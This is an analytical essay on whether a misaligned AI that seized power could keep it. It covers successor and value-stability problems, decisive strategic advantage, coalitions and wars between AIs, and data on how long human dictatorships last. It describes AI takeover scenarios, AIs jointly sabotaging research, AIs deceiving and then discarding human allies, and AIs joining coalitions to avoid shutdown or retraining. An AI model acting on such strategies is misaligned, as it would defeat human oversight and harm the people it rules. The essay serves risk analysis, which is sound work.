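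Some proposals avoid this by keeping part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests allowing only successors that follow the same proof rule, but asks whether this would be too limiting, since they could never improve their logic. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's call for research on tiling, suggests keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces becomes more powerful.

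Another approach, logical induction, gives up certainty by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims instead of demanding proofs. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published it in 2016, and a reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own future judgments in a limited sense. Trusting a successor's choices takes more than that. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a technical note, finds that an agent's errors in predicting its future choices carry through to the final guarantee without growing. The errors are a permanent obstacle unless they shrink to zero as the agent learns, and nothing ensures that they will.

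An AI could have good successors despite Löb's theorem. People often trust their successors without proof, and an AI could likewise rely on tests and track records. But each handover would then carry some risk. If the chance of losing the original values is 1% at each redesign, an AI has about a 50% chance of keeping them through 69 redesigns, or 69 years at one redesign a year. To have the same chance of keeping them for a million years at that risk, it could redesign itself only about once every 14,500 years.

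### Whether a misaligned AI would improve itself

Salib concludes that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to. People fear a smarter AI because its goals might differ from theirs, and an AI should fear a smarter AI for the same reason.

Whether an AI would improve itself depends on which of three abilities comes first: improving AI, seeing the danger in doing so, or aligning the improved version. Salib thinks the most likely of the six possible orders is that AI systems will see the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, but very few can do leading AI research. There also seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. He therefore expects progress to level off for a time at about human ability, if AI systems have any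 influence over it.

*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. There are several reasons to think that Salib's argument is weaker than it looks:

- Some improvements barely touch an AI's goals. It could buy faster chips, for example. Salib replies that running much faster might change how a mind works, and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. But once an AI has taken over, it has much less reason to care whether people notice.
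- An AI that expects a rival to destroy it may prefer a successor with roughly the right values to no successor at all.
- AI systems can improve without any of them deciding that it is a good idea. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, describe coding agents that edit their own code, in a process that usually favors versions with high scores on programming tests. They found that high scores are a poor guide to whether a version will go on to produce better ones. A good test score seems an even worse guide to whether its descendants will share its goals.

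Salib accepts that people might build a superhuman AI directly, but he suggests that AI systems could band together to sabotage the research.

An AI that has seized power would still face the successor problem. In the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively…*, one commenter expects AI to be able to take over before it can create a more powerful AI that perfectly shares its values. If so, the new ruler would face the problem its makers failed to solve. Until it succeeded, it would have to choose between staying as it is and creating a successor that might not share its values.

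### Immortality and unity among copies

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by William MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that living forever doesn't keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, yet people keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that future AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that the rest of the mind can't affect.

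This seems right as a reply to anyone who infers stable values from immortality alone, but it is weaker evidence that an AI couldn't stabilize its values if it tried. Organizations replace their members, which an AI needn't do. An old program usually fails because the machines and other programs around it have changed, while its own file can stay identical. The analogy applies to an AI that has to keep up with a changing world, because such an AI would need constant revision, and each revision could alter its goals.

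An AI ruler made of many copies would also have to keep those copies united. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition could favor groups of copied minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He was writing about emulations of human brains, which could be copied as easily as any software. Hanson disputed this in a reply the next year. The dispute matters because an AI ruler could govern without most of the precautions that human rulers take against their own officials if its copies stayed united, but could face a civil war if they didn't.

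Copies of an AI are more likely to fight each other if each one's goals refer to itself. Salib argues that training will probably produce such goals because it usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. An AI trained to bend metal, for example, will probably learn to maximize the metal that *it* bends.

But his own account of misgeneralization casts doubt on that. If the AI is the only one bending metal during training, the goals "I bend metal" and "metal gets bent" earn the same reward, and it could learn either. Salib also points out that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people, because they could show each other their code, and an exact copy could guess what another was planning. But the copies would have different experiences over time, so after fifty years, one running Brazil might no longer be able to reliably predict what one running Norway would do.

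### What standing still would cost

Resetting agents to a tested version would undo much of the drift that comes from experience and keep copies from diverging. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that agents needn't each hold the ruler's values separately, because they could all defer to a central interpreter, or to a small group of interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts. Other agents could check that they deferred. This would also help when concepts shift, since all the agents would at least adopt the same new meaning.

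Redesign is harder to make safe because testing works best when the testers are at least as capable as the agent they test. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making each new version only slightly stronger than the last and having many fast copies of the old version check the new one's decisions. Smaller steps are probably safer, but the AI needs more of them to reach the same level, so splitting one redesign into ten helps only if each step carries less than about a tenth of the original risk.

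The surest way for an AI ruler to protect its values is to stop changing, which means no redesigns, no new science and no philosophy that could unsettle them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some values might even last only if the ruler refuses to reflect on them. They say it isn't impossible that all institutions that thought hard enough about ethics would end up behaving in much the same way. If so, only a ruler that had stopped thinking about ethics could keep strange values forever.

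Stagnation has drawbacks even for a ruler with no enemies. Everitt and colleagues note that realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring, because exploring looks wasteful by their present goals, and an agent that explores too little can get stuck with false beliefs about the world. Resetting guards also erases what they have learned, so a trick that fools one guard will fool the next fresh copy too, unless someone recorded what happened and briefed the replacement.

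A ruler that rarely redesigns itself loses much more if it has rivals who keep improving. Suppose an AI is a hundred times as powerful as its strongest rival and then stops developing. The rival catches up in about 48 years if its power grows by 10% a year, and in less than seven if its power doubles every year. At either rate, a ruler that redesigned itself once every 14,500 years would lose its lead long before the first redesign.

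The ruler could stop redesigning itself at technological maturity, though, because there would be no better design to adopt. The total risk would depend on how many redesigns it took to reach that point. With 20 redesigns at a 1% risk each, the AI would have an 82% chance of keeping its values. At 10% each, the chance would be 12%. A rival willing to take the 10% risks might well reach maturity sooner than a ruler that held out for 1%, so a cautious ruler would have to stop its rivals from improving or accept some of the same risks itself.

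## Whether rival AIs would prevent or undo a takeover

An AI ruler can safely improve slowly, or not at all, only if no rival is close enough to overtake it. Whether one is depends largely on how far ahead the ruler was when it took power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a large enough lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages that are enough for complete world domination. An AI without one might never take over, because other AI systems would help to stop it. Or it might take over as one of several partners, who could later turn on each other.

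### What makes a lead decisive

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists the main influences he identified on the gap between projects. Faster progress makes the gap bigger. The gap shrinks if ideas leak to competitors, or if a government regulates the leader or confiscates its winnings. It lasts longer if a project that gets far enough ahead can easily stay there.

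In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thinks a lead like that could be decisive if progress were accelerating. A second project might begin its own rapid rise before the first had finished, and still be far weaker when the first reached superintelligence.

A decisive advantage matters only if its holder uses it. For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't try to conquer the world with them. A commenter on Grace's guide suggests that the country would probably have refused even a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, whereas an AI focused on the very long run might accept it. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage.

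Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to the guide, doubts that a small group would get that far. New technologies usually spread, because they are more useful when more people use them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he calls conceivable but unlikely. One commenter replies that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could control the major armies, or steal. Christiano answers that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war. He thinks other people are more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to get away with stealing theirs.

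### A six-month lead under two kinds of growth

Suppose two AI systems follow the same path of growth, but one started six months earlier. If the power of each grows by 10% every six months, the leader is always 1.1 times as powerful as the follower, however powerful they both become.

Growth accelerates when greater power also raises the growth rate. A simple case is hyperbolic growth:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

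Here *Y*(*t*) is power after *t* years, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is power at the start, and *k* is the strength of the feedback from power to growth. If the leader starts at 1 and *k* is 0.2, a follower six months behind starts at 0.91, so the leader again starts with 1.1 times the follower's power.

| Time since the start | Leader's power | Follower's power | Ratio under accelerating growth | Ratio under steady growth |
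| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 years 6 months | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 years 11 months | 60 | 8.6 | 7 | 1.1 |
| One week short of 5 years | 260 | 9.6 | 27 | 1.1 |

The follower stays six months behind, but under accelerating growth the leader's power multiplies by a larger factor every six months. The formula gives infinite power at five years, which is impossible, so the acceleration must stop before then. If it stopped at a power of 260, the follower would reach the same level six months later and the lead would be gone. The leader would have to use those months to disarm the follower or block its growth.

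The example also assumes that the follower copies nothing. Kokotajlo (2019) responded to the objection that, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, other projects would always be only slightly weaker than the frontrunner and would form coalitions against it. He argued that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be decisive if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he retracted a key step in this argument because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

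Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars accelerating up an on-ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, which represents discoveries that everyone can use, the time between them shrinks dramatically. When a leader gets most of its new ideas from public discoveries, keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thinks a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research could probably get a decisive advantage.

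### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson applied the hyperbolic equation to national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI can do all work, an economy can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, so bigger economies would grow faster. The largest would eventually produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

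Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could outgrow it. It would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible for a country that leads in AI, since Britain's share grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs, and semiconductors especially depend on suppliers in many countries. But even if output temporarily fell to a third of its level everywhere, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half.

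Davidson takes copying more seriously. Other countries can train their models on the outputs of the leader's AI, hack its computers, or take apart its robots. The leader's companies would also want to sell their inventions abroad, and they would do much of their manufacturing there because no single country has most of the world's factories and workers. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, with obedient AI systems running the government and the economy.

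A misaligned AI that had taken over a leading country would be in much the same position as that group. It wouldn't need to let companies pursue foreign sales, and it might keep secrets better than people do. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong post argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would know anything worth stealing. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But the AI would still have to do without foreign factories or send its designs abroad to use them.

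A single company would have a harder time. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every year, the rate he expected soon after AGI, it would need nearly nine years to pass the rest of the world, even if the rest didn't grow. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible.

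Space could make a temporary lead permanent. A leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would catch up, as the follower does in the six-month example. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. If a country took 90% of the solar system's resources while it had 90% of the world's output, it would keep that share after its technological lead had disappeared. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources, so space might only preserve dominance that a country already had.

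His analysis leaves out war, which is a serious omission because a country about to fall hopelessly behind has a strong reason to strike first. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this to nuclear weapons. A country that hears its enemy will have them next year can surrender or try something desperate to destroy the program, while a country that already has them has a reason to act before its enemy catches up. The same reasoning would apply to an AI outgrowing its rivals and to those rivals.

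### Many AIs of similar strength

Robin Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that if no AI is far more capable than the rest, each will be constrained by the others. He expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems that have similar abilities and improve gradually. Competition already limits the harm that people and organizations do to one another. An army has to consider that other armies might oppose it, and an employer that its workers can leave. An AI would likewise face other AI systems, and people would have AI advisers. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped picking up passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it.

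Hanson admits that an AI in charge of an army could do substantial damage before the government cut off its supplies, but he says coups are a familiar problem. He sees no more reason to worry about other people losing an army to an AI than to a group of humans. One AI could overwhelm the rest only with an advance far larger than has been usual in computing or other broad areas of technology.

So far, the gaps between developers have been small enough to support his picture. Davidson reports that OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer, was enough to make such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Kokotajlo considers technological leads of four months to three years reasonably common. A lead at the short end of that range would leave the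 follower strong enough to resist if growth were steady, but might not if growth were accelerating. Today's small gaps are therefore reassuring only if progress stays fairly steady or ideas keep spreading.

A balance among AI systems could also hold because attempts to seize the world are risky, and an AI that could grow rich within the law might prefer to do that. Every AI also has to expect that newer ones will surpass it, so it might support laws that protect the property of the weak. Those laws could protect humans too, but only as long as no group of AI systems could rewrite them to exclude humans while keeping their own protections.

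### Takeover by a coalition

The comparison with human rivals assumes that AI systems would take different sides. In a discussion below his review, Kokotajlo describes a coup instead, in which powerful AI systems join together to replace the human order with one they prefer. None of them would need to be much stronger than the others. A commenter on LessWrong's link to Hanson's essay adds that rival factions may never form, because the AI systems might all have similar values. They might be copies of one base model, or different models with similar designs and training.

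But AI systems won't necessarily act together just because they are similar. Clever people could probably dominate everyone else if they acted together, but they rarely think of themselves as a group, and their interests divide them along other lines. AI systems might likewise side with the companies, countries or people they work for. Grace points out that if different people controlled different copies, AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity without any one of them having a decisive advantage.

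Copies of the same misaligned AI seem most likely to unite, especially if their goals concern the state of the world rather than themselves. A coalition of different AI systems would need some confidence about what happens after it wins. Davidson raises this problem for trading blocs. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee the second split may prefer not to form the first bloc.

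He doesn't find the objection decisive. Groups of people stage coups despite the risk of being overthrown later, and a shared ideology or a credible promise could hold the winners together. AI systems that expected humans to shut them down or retrain them would have less to lose, so they might join a coalition they didn't expect to last.

### How the victors could fall out

Political scientists often explain wars with the *bargaining model*, which James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys resources, so both sides would usually prefer some division of what they're disputing to fighting over it. They fight when they can't agree on who would win, or can't trust each other to keep to a deal.

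Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have taken over together and have to divide the world's resources, counted as 100 units. In a war, each would have an even chance of getting everything, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. Each would therefore expect 40 units on average from war, so both should prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 60 units.

Now suppose A is improving faster, and by next year would have an 80% chance of winning. War would then be worth 70 units to A, so B could expect at most 30 from any deal A would accept. But B can expect 40 by fighting today. A could promise not to exploit its future strength, but if B can't enforce the promise, B does better to attack now.

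In general, if A's chance of winning is going to rise from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, B has a reason to attack early when

$$100(p_2 - p_1) > c_A + c_B$$

In the example, the shift is worth 30 units and the losses from war add up to 20. If each side lost 20 units from war, B would do better to wait, so very destructive weapons could help keep the peace.

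The model includes several reasons to expect war between AI systems and humans. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently, so they could disagree about who would win. AI capabilities also keep growing, sometimes in jumps, which shifts the balance of power. Limits on war usually depend on things both sides have and want to protect, such as cities and civilians, which an AI may lack.

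Some of these problems would be milder between two AI systems. Both would have data centres to protect, and they might let each other inspect their code, which would help them agree on their chances of winning a conflict. But shifts in power could be a worse problem, because either system could improve or copy itself much faster than a country can raise an army.

### Binding agreements and joint successors

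Two AI rulers could try to make their promises enforceable. In Forethought's essay on persistence, MacAskill suggests that countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce. Both sides would align all their military and police AI systems with the treaty, so that those systems would refuse orders to break it. Each side would need to verify that the other had done this, which MacAskill thinks would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals clearly from its neural network. Such a treaty would let both sides avoid the waste of war or economic conflict.

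This addresses the main weakness of A's promise, because next year A's own army would refuse to exploit its strength. But inspecting every known system isn't enough if A can hide a factory or a data centre and build an army there that never agreed to the treaty. The partners would need to keep inspecting each other's territory as well as each other's software.

They could go further and build a single successor to replace them both. Its goals would combine theirs in agreed proportions, and they would hand their weapons and factories over to it. A could then no longer outgrow B, because neither would have its own forces. The change might make little practical difference to humans under the successor's rule.

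Hanson finds it quite implausible that all advanced AI systems would naturally merge in this way. Each partner would face the successor problem of making sure the new system shared its goals, and would also have to check that the other hadn't secretly biased the system toward its own. They would also have to decide who disarms first. They could transfer their forces in small steps to limit what either could gain by cheating, but a rapid shift in power might not leave enough time. A joint successor therefore seems most feasible between AI systems that understand each other well and are improving at similar rates.

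### Competition that technology doesn't remove

Karnofsky says competition between societies seems to be the source of instability that technology is least likely to remove. Even a ruler that no longer had to fear ageing, disorder at home or natural disasters could be attacked from abroad by enemies with advanced technology of their own.

He suggests several ways competition might end anyway. The first to develop AI that automates science might turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' lead, and unify the Earth. The major powers might foresee this and divide the galaxy between them. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

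The last possibility is a form of *defence dominance*, in which holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than conquering it. MacAskill points out in Forethought's essay that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody found a way to overcome them. At technological maturity, however, there would be no new weapons to overcome defences. If defenders had the advantage then, and each star system was very hard to conquer, the first division of territory could last indefinitely, changing only when rulers chose to trade or give away what they held.

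In such a world, several AI systems could each rule their own territory permanently, so permanence does not require world-scale control. It is harder to judge whether the Earth could stay divided like this, because rivals on one planet would be much closer together than rivals around different stars, and a single war could damage all of them.

If nothing ends the competition, it may determine what the rulers become. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an *evolutionary future*, one that develops through competition in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers but tended to win when the two fought over territory, because farmland fed more people. AI systems that could copy and modify themselves might change much faster. Those that spent resources on anything except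 growth and defence might lose to those that didn't, until none of the original rulers' values were left.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If such a future is inevitable when all three are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. For example, if each condition has a 50% chance of holding given that the ones before it failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. Karnofsky adds that such competition might be predictable overall even if its details were unstable, because it would keep favouring the most aggressive and productive competitors.

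### What humans could gain from a war between AIs

A war between two AIs would leave one of them in charge unless people took power during the fighting. The winner would have weapons good enough to beat an AI, and unarmed people would be a much weaker opponent. The war could also kill many of the people who might have taken power later.

People would have a better chance if an AI faction needed their help, because they could bargain for weapons or territory. The commenter on Hanson's essay expects AI factions to recruit human supporters at first, partly by lying to them very persuasively, and to dispose of them once the conflict is over. As the AI systems grew stronger, human allies would hinder them more than help them. Many of the local groups that joined the Spanish against the Aztecs wrongly expected to keep their advantages after the victory.

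A war between AIs would be more promising for humans if it destroyed both sides' data centres and power stations, and if enough people survived but no working copy of either AI did. An early war would also help humans more than a later one, because people would still run much of the economy and control some of the weapons. If an AI coalition stayed together for its first few decades, its later collapse might not give humans any chance to regain control.

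## How long dictatorships last and how they end

No AI has ruled a country, so the evidence on how rulers lose power comes from human rulers. Political scientists have recorded how hundreds of modern dictators took office, how long they stayed and what removed them. On average, they lost office after about seven years. Whether an AI ruler would last much longer depends on why the dictators fell, because an AI might be immune to some of the causes but not others.

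### Leaders, regimes and autocracy

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by its basic rules, written or not, about which group the leaders come from and who can influence policy, so a regime can outlive its leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, the same regime continued under Hosni Mubarak, who came from Sadat's inner circle. A country can also stay autocratic when its regime changes, as Iran did when clerics took power from the Shah in 1979.

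The question of how long dictatorships last therefore has several answers, which roughly match the different questions about an AI's rule.

| What lasts | What ends it | Average length | Closest question about an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leader's time in office | The leader loses power | About 7 years | Does the same AI stay in power? |
| A regime | A different group takes over, under different rules | About 14 years | Do AIs with the same goals stay in power? |
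| Autocracy of any kind | The country becomes a democracy | About 28 years | Does AI rule of any kind continue? |

The last figure is rougher than the others. It follows from a comparison by Geddes and colleagues, who found that counting only transitions to democracy makes regimes look about twice as durable as they are.

More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader led to democracy. The second figure is the nearest historical equivalent to *q*, the chance that humans take over when a ruler falls in the simple model of AI rulers replacing one another, and it comes from countries full of people who could have taken power. Geddes and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that democracy is less likely to follow when the dictator had wide personal discretion, when someone forced the regime out, and when its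 end was violent. The fall of an AI ruler would probably meet all three conditions. Democratization has become more common since the Cold War, but it would be optimistic to assume that humans would do better after an AI's fall than they have done after a dictator's.

### Which regimes last longest

In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) based a theory of transitions on the differences between types of regime. In a military regime, officers rule as a group and can restrain their leader. In a dominant-party regime, a party controls policy and appointments. In a personalist regime, one leader controls them, whether or not he is a military officer.

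Military regimes collapse most often, at a rate of about 13% a year, which implies an average life of just under eight years and an even chance of lasting five. Personalist and party regimes collapse less often, and party regimes tend to last longest of the three. Monarchies, which the 2014 dataset counts separately, collapse at a rate of about 2% a year, which implies an average life of fifty years.

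Leaders of party regimes lose office a little more often than monarchs, but their regimes usually survive the change. Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* explains why a party helps. Ambitious people will support a dictator if they expect a share of power later, and they can believe a promise of this when the party really controls access to office and looks likely to last. Personalist dictators and their regimes fall at similar rates, because often little holds the regime together once the leader has gone.

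An AI governing through copies of itself would have a personalist dictator's freedom of action, but its regime wouldn't depend on one person staying alive. It also wouldn't need to offer its agents careers, provided they already shared its goals.

### Who removes dictators

The Archigos dataset lists whoever actually held power in a country, even if someone else had the title, and covers democratic leaders as well as autocrats. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's *Introducing Archigos* describes data on 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and a later version of the dataset runs to the end of 2015. The median leader stayed in power for two years. The mean was just over four years because a few leaders stayed for decades, and the top 5% ruled for more than 16 years. About 19% of the entries end in an irregular exit, such as a coup, a revolt or an assassination, and another 2% end in removal by a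 foreign state.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish the cause for 303 of the 316.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
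| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for any forced removal by an insider, with or without the army, such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Coups remain the most common cause even if one leaves out dictators who ruled for less than a year, who may have been easier to remove. They make up a smaller share of all departures, probably a little under half, since only about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016).

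### Why established autocrats are hard to remove

Dictators rarely control enough resources to rule alone. They need the support of generals, party officials or other powerful allies to stay in power, and Svolik calls this group the *ruling coalition*. The dictator promises its members a share of power. No court can enforce the promise, so their only real protection is the threat to overthrow him if he breaks it.

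The threat of a coup doesn't fully restrain a dictator, because coups can fail and failed plotters often die. His allies also can't see everything he does. If he dismisses a general or takes control of a security agency, they may not be sure that he is trying to cheat them, or that a coup would succeed. So he sometimes gets away with taking more power, which makes a later coup harder.

A dictator who succeeds in several grabs for power may become what Svolik calls an *established autocrat*, whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Until then he is in a *contested autocracy*, where the threat of a coup still restrains him. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Svolik's formal version of the theory, uses this difference to explain why dictators' tenures vary so much. Most dictators never become established. For example, if it took four successful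 grabs for power, and each carried a 30% risk of a successful coup, only about 24% of dictators would become established.

The few who do can last a very long time. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century and then retired. Other established autocrats lost power through events their allies didn't control. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and a stroke killed Joseph Stalin. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, find a similar pattern among military strongmen, the officers who have escaped the control of other officers. Insurgents, crowds and invaders remove these strongmen more often than they remove military regimes or civilian dictators.

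Long-serving dictators would look safer than new ones even if none of them ever became more secure. Suppose half of all dictators have a 20% chance of falling each year and the other half have a 2% chance. In the first year the average risk is 11%. Ten years later most of the high-risk dictators have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4%, although no individual's risk has changed. Svolik's theory gives a good reason to think that some dictators entrench themselves, but a falling rate of removal doesn't prove it. Similarly, if an AI survived its first decade in power, that wouldn't prove it had become more secure.

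Political institutions can restrain a dictator by making his behavior easier to see. When a politburo has fixed members and regular meetings, its members notice if he starts to ignore it, and they are less likely to launch a coup over a misunderstanding. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such institutions work only if backed by a credible threat of rebellion. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) add that challengers must be willing to hold back once they have a share of power, and the ruler must be willing to accept less of it.

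This weakens the hope of bargaining with an AI ruler for a parliament or a charter of rights. An AI might grant these because it valued them. But if it granted them only to keep people quiet, it could withdraw them as soon as people had no way to punish it.

### Coups and revolutions as starting points

Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who take power irregularly are over three times as likely to lose it irregularly. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports, from Archigos data for 1945 to 2015, that 158 of the 308 leaders who entered irregularly (51%) also left irregularly, compared with 14.5% of those who entered by the rules. An AI takeover would be irregular. But part of the difference probably comes from the countries rather than the leaders, since states with weak institutions tend to have repeated coups.

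Regimes born in violent social revolution, such as those in the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, are an exception. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that these regimes are unusually durable. Their radical early policies provoke wars with enemies at home and abroad, and those that survive come out with a united elite, a strong and loyal army, and no independent organizations left to challenge them. Others are overthrown, like the Khmer Rouge, who took over Cambodia in 1975 and lost power to a Vietnamese invasion less than four years later.

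An AI that defeated the world's armies and disarmed the survivors would resemble a revolutionary regime that had won its early wars. An AI that took over by bribing officials or sharing power with human partners would start out more like a coup leader, surrounded by people who had just helped overthrow a government and could try again.

### Which causes would apply to an AI

*AGI and Lock-in* divides coups and other internal rebellions into those that the state's essential supporters start or allow, and those that succeed despite those supporters' resistance. A fully automated regime with loyal agents wouldn't need to fear betrayal by its supporters, but an AI ruler that still depended on human officers or engineers would.

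If an AI ruler's AI agents came to have different goals from its own, they would be in much the same position as a dictator's allies, with access to the ruler's weapons and no higher authority to settle disputes. The ruler would therefore be safe from the most common cause of a dictator's fall, overthrow by allies, only if its copies and successors stayed loyal.

*Popular uprisings.* Many uprisings also depend on what the regime's supporters do. Svolik's example of a dictator brought down by the masses is Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 turned against him at a rally that his own government had called. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the crowd. Protests spread, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested him, and they executed him after a summary trial. Loyal machines would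 have gone on using force, so an uprising against an AI with an automated army would have to succeed without the army's defection. How often that could happen depends on what people could still do to resist.

*Pressure to democratize.* Dictators who step down have usually weighed the danger of staying against the danger of leaving. Among personalist dictators, 69% suffer exile, prison or death after they lose power, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Geddes and colleagues think this helps explain why personalist dictators rarely negotiate their departure. An AI that expected humans to delete it would have no more reason to negotiate than these dictators do. It might accept a deal that guaranteed its survival, but humans would struggle to make that promise believable and might be unwise to keep it.

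*Assassination.* For an AI with distant backups, the closest equivalent would be an attack on a flaw that all its copies shared.

*Foreign intervention.* An AI that controlled only part of the world could still lose a war. A world-scale ruler would have no foreign enemies and would face no outside influence short of war. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. However, a rival AI could bring back both dangers, and it might emerge inside the ruler's own territory.

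### Ageing and succession

Of the ways dictators lose power, death from old age is the one an AI would most obviously escape. This may be a smaller advantage than it sounds, because most dictators lose power in some other way first. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

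The economist Bryan Caplan gives succession much more weight. In a 2005 Econlib post summarizing his chapter on the risk of a stable totalitarian world order, he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived inherently or by accident. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving toward a market economy. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. He concludes that succession is the key to how long such regimes last, and that the great technological danger is anything that helps them solve the problem of succession.

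Sandberg and Caplan can both be right because they address different questions. Sandberg's figure measures how long one person stays in office. Caplan asks how long a regime keeps its aims, which changed in Moscow and Beijing while the same parties stayed in power. He also focuses on a few extreme regimes, whereas most of the dictators counted in an average are much weaker.

Ending ageing would prolong a dictator's rule much more if he faced few other threats. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of losing power to coups and other threats, and a 4% chance of dying naturally. (Real death rates rise with age, but a constant rate keeps the sums simple.) He would last 8.3 years on average, or 12.5 without ageing. An established autocrat with the same chance of dying naturally, but only a 1% chance each year of losing power in other ways, would last 20 years on average, or 100 without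 ageing.

Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that immortality alone would do little to keep an ordinary ruler in power. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that no one could depose, because that AI would already have dealt with the threats other than death.

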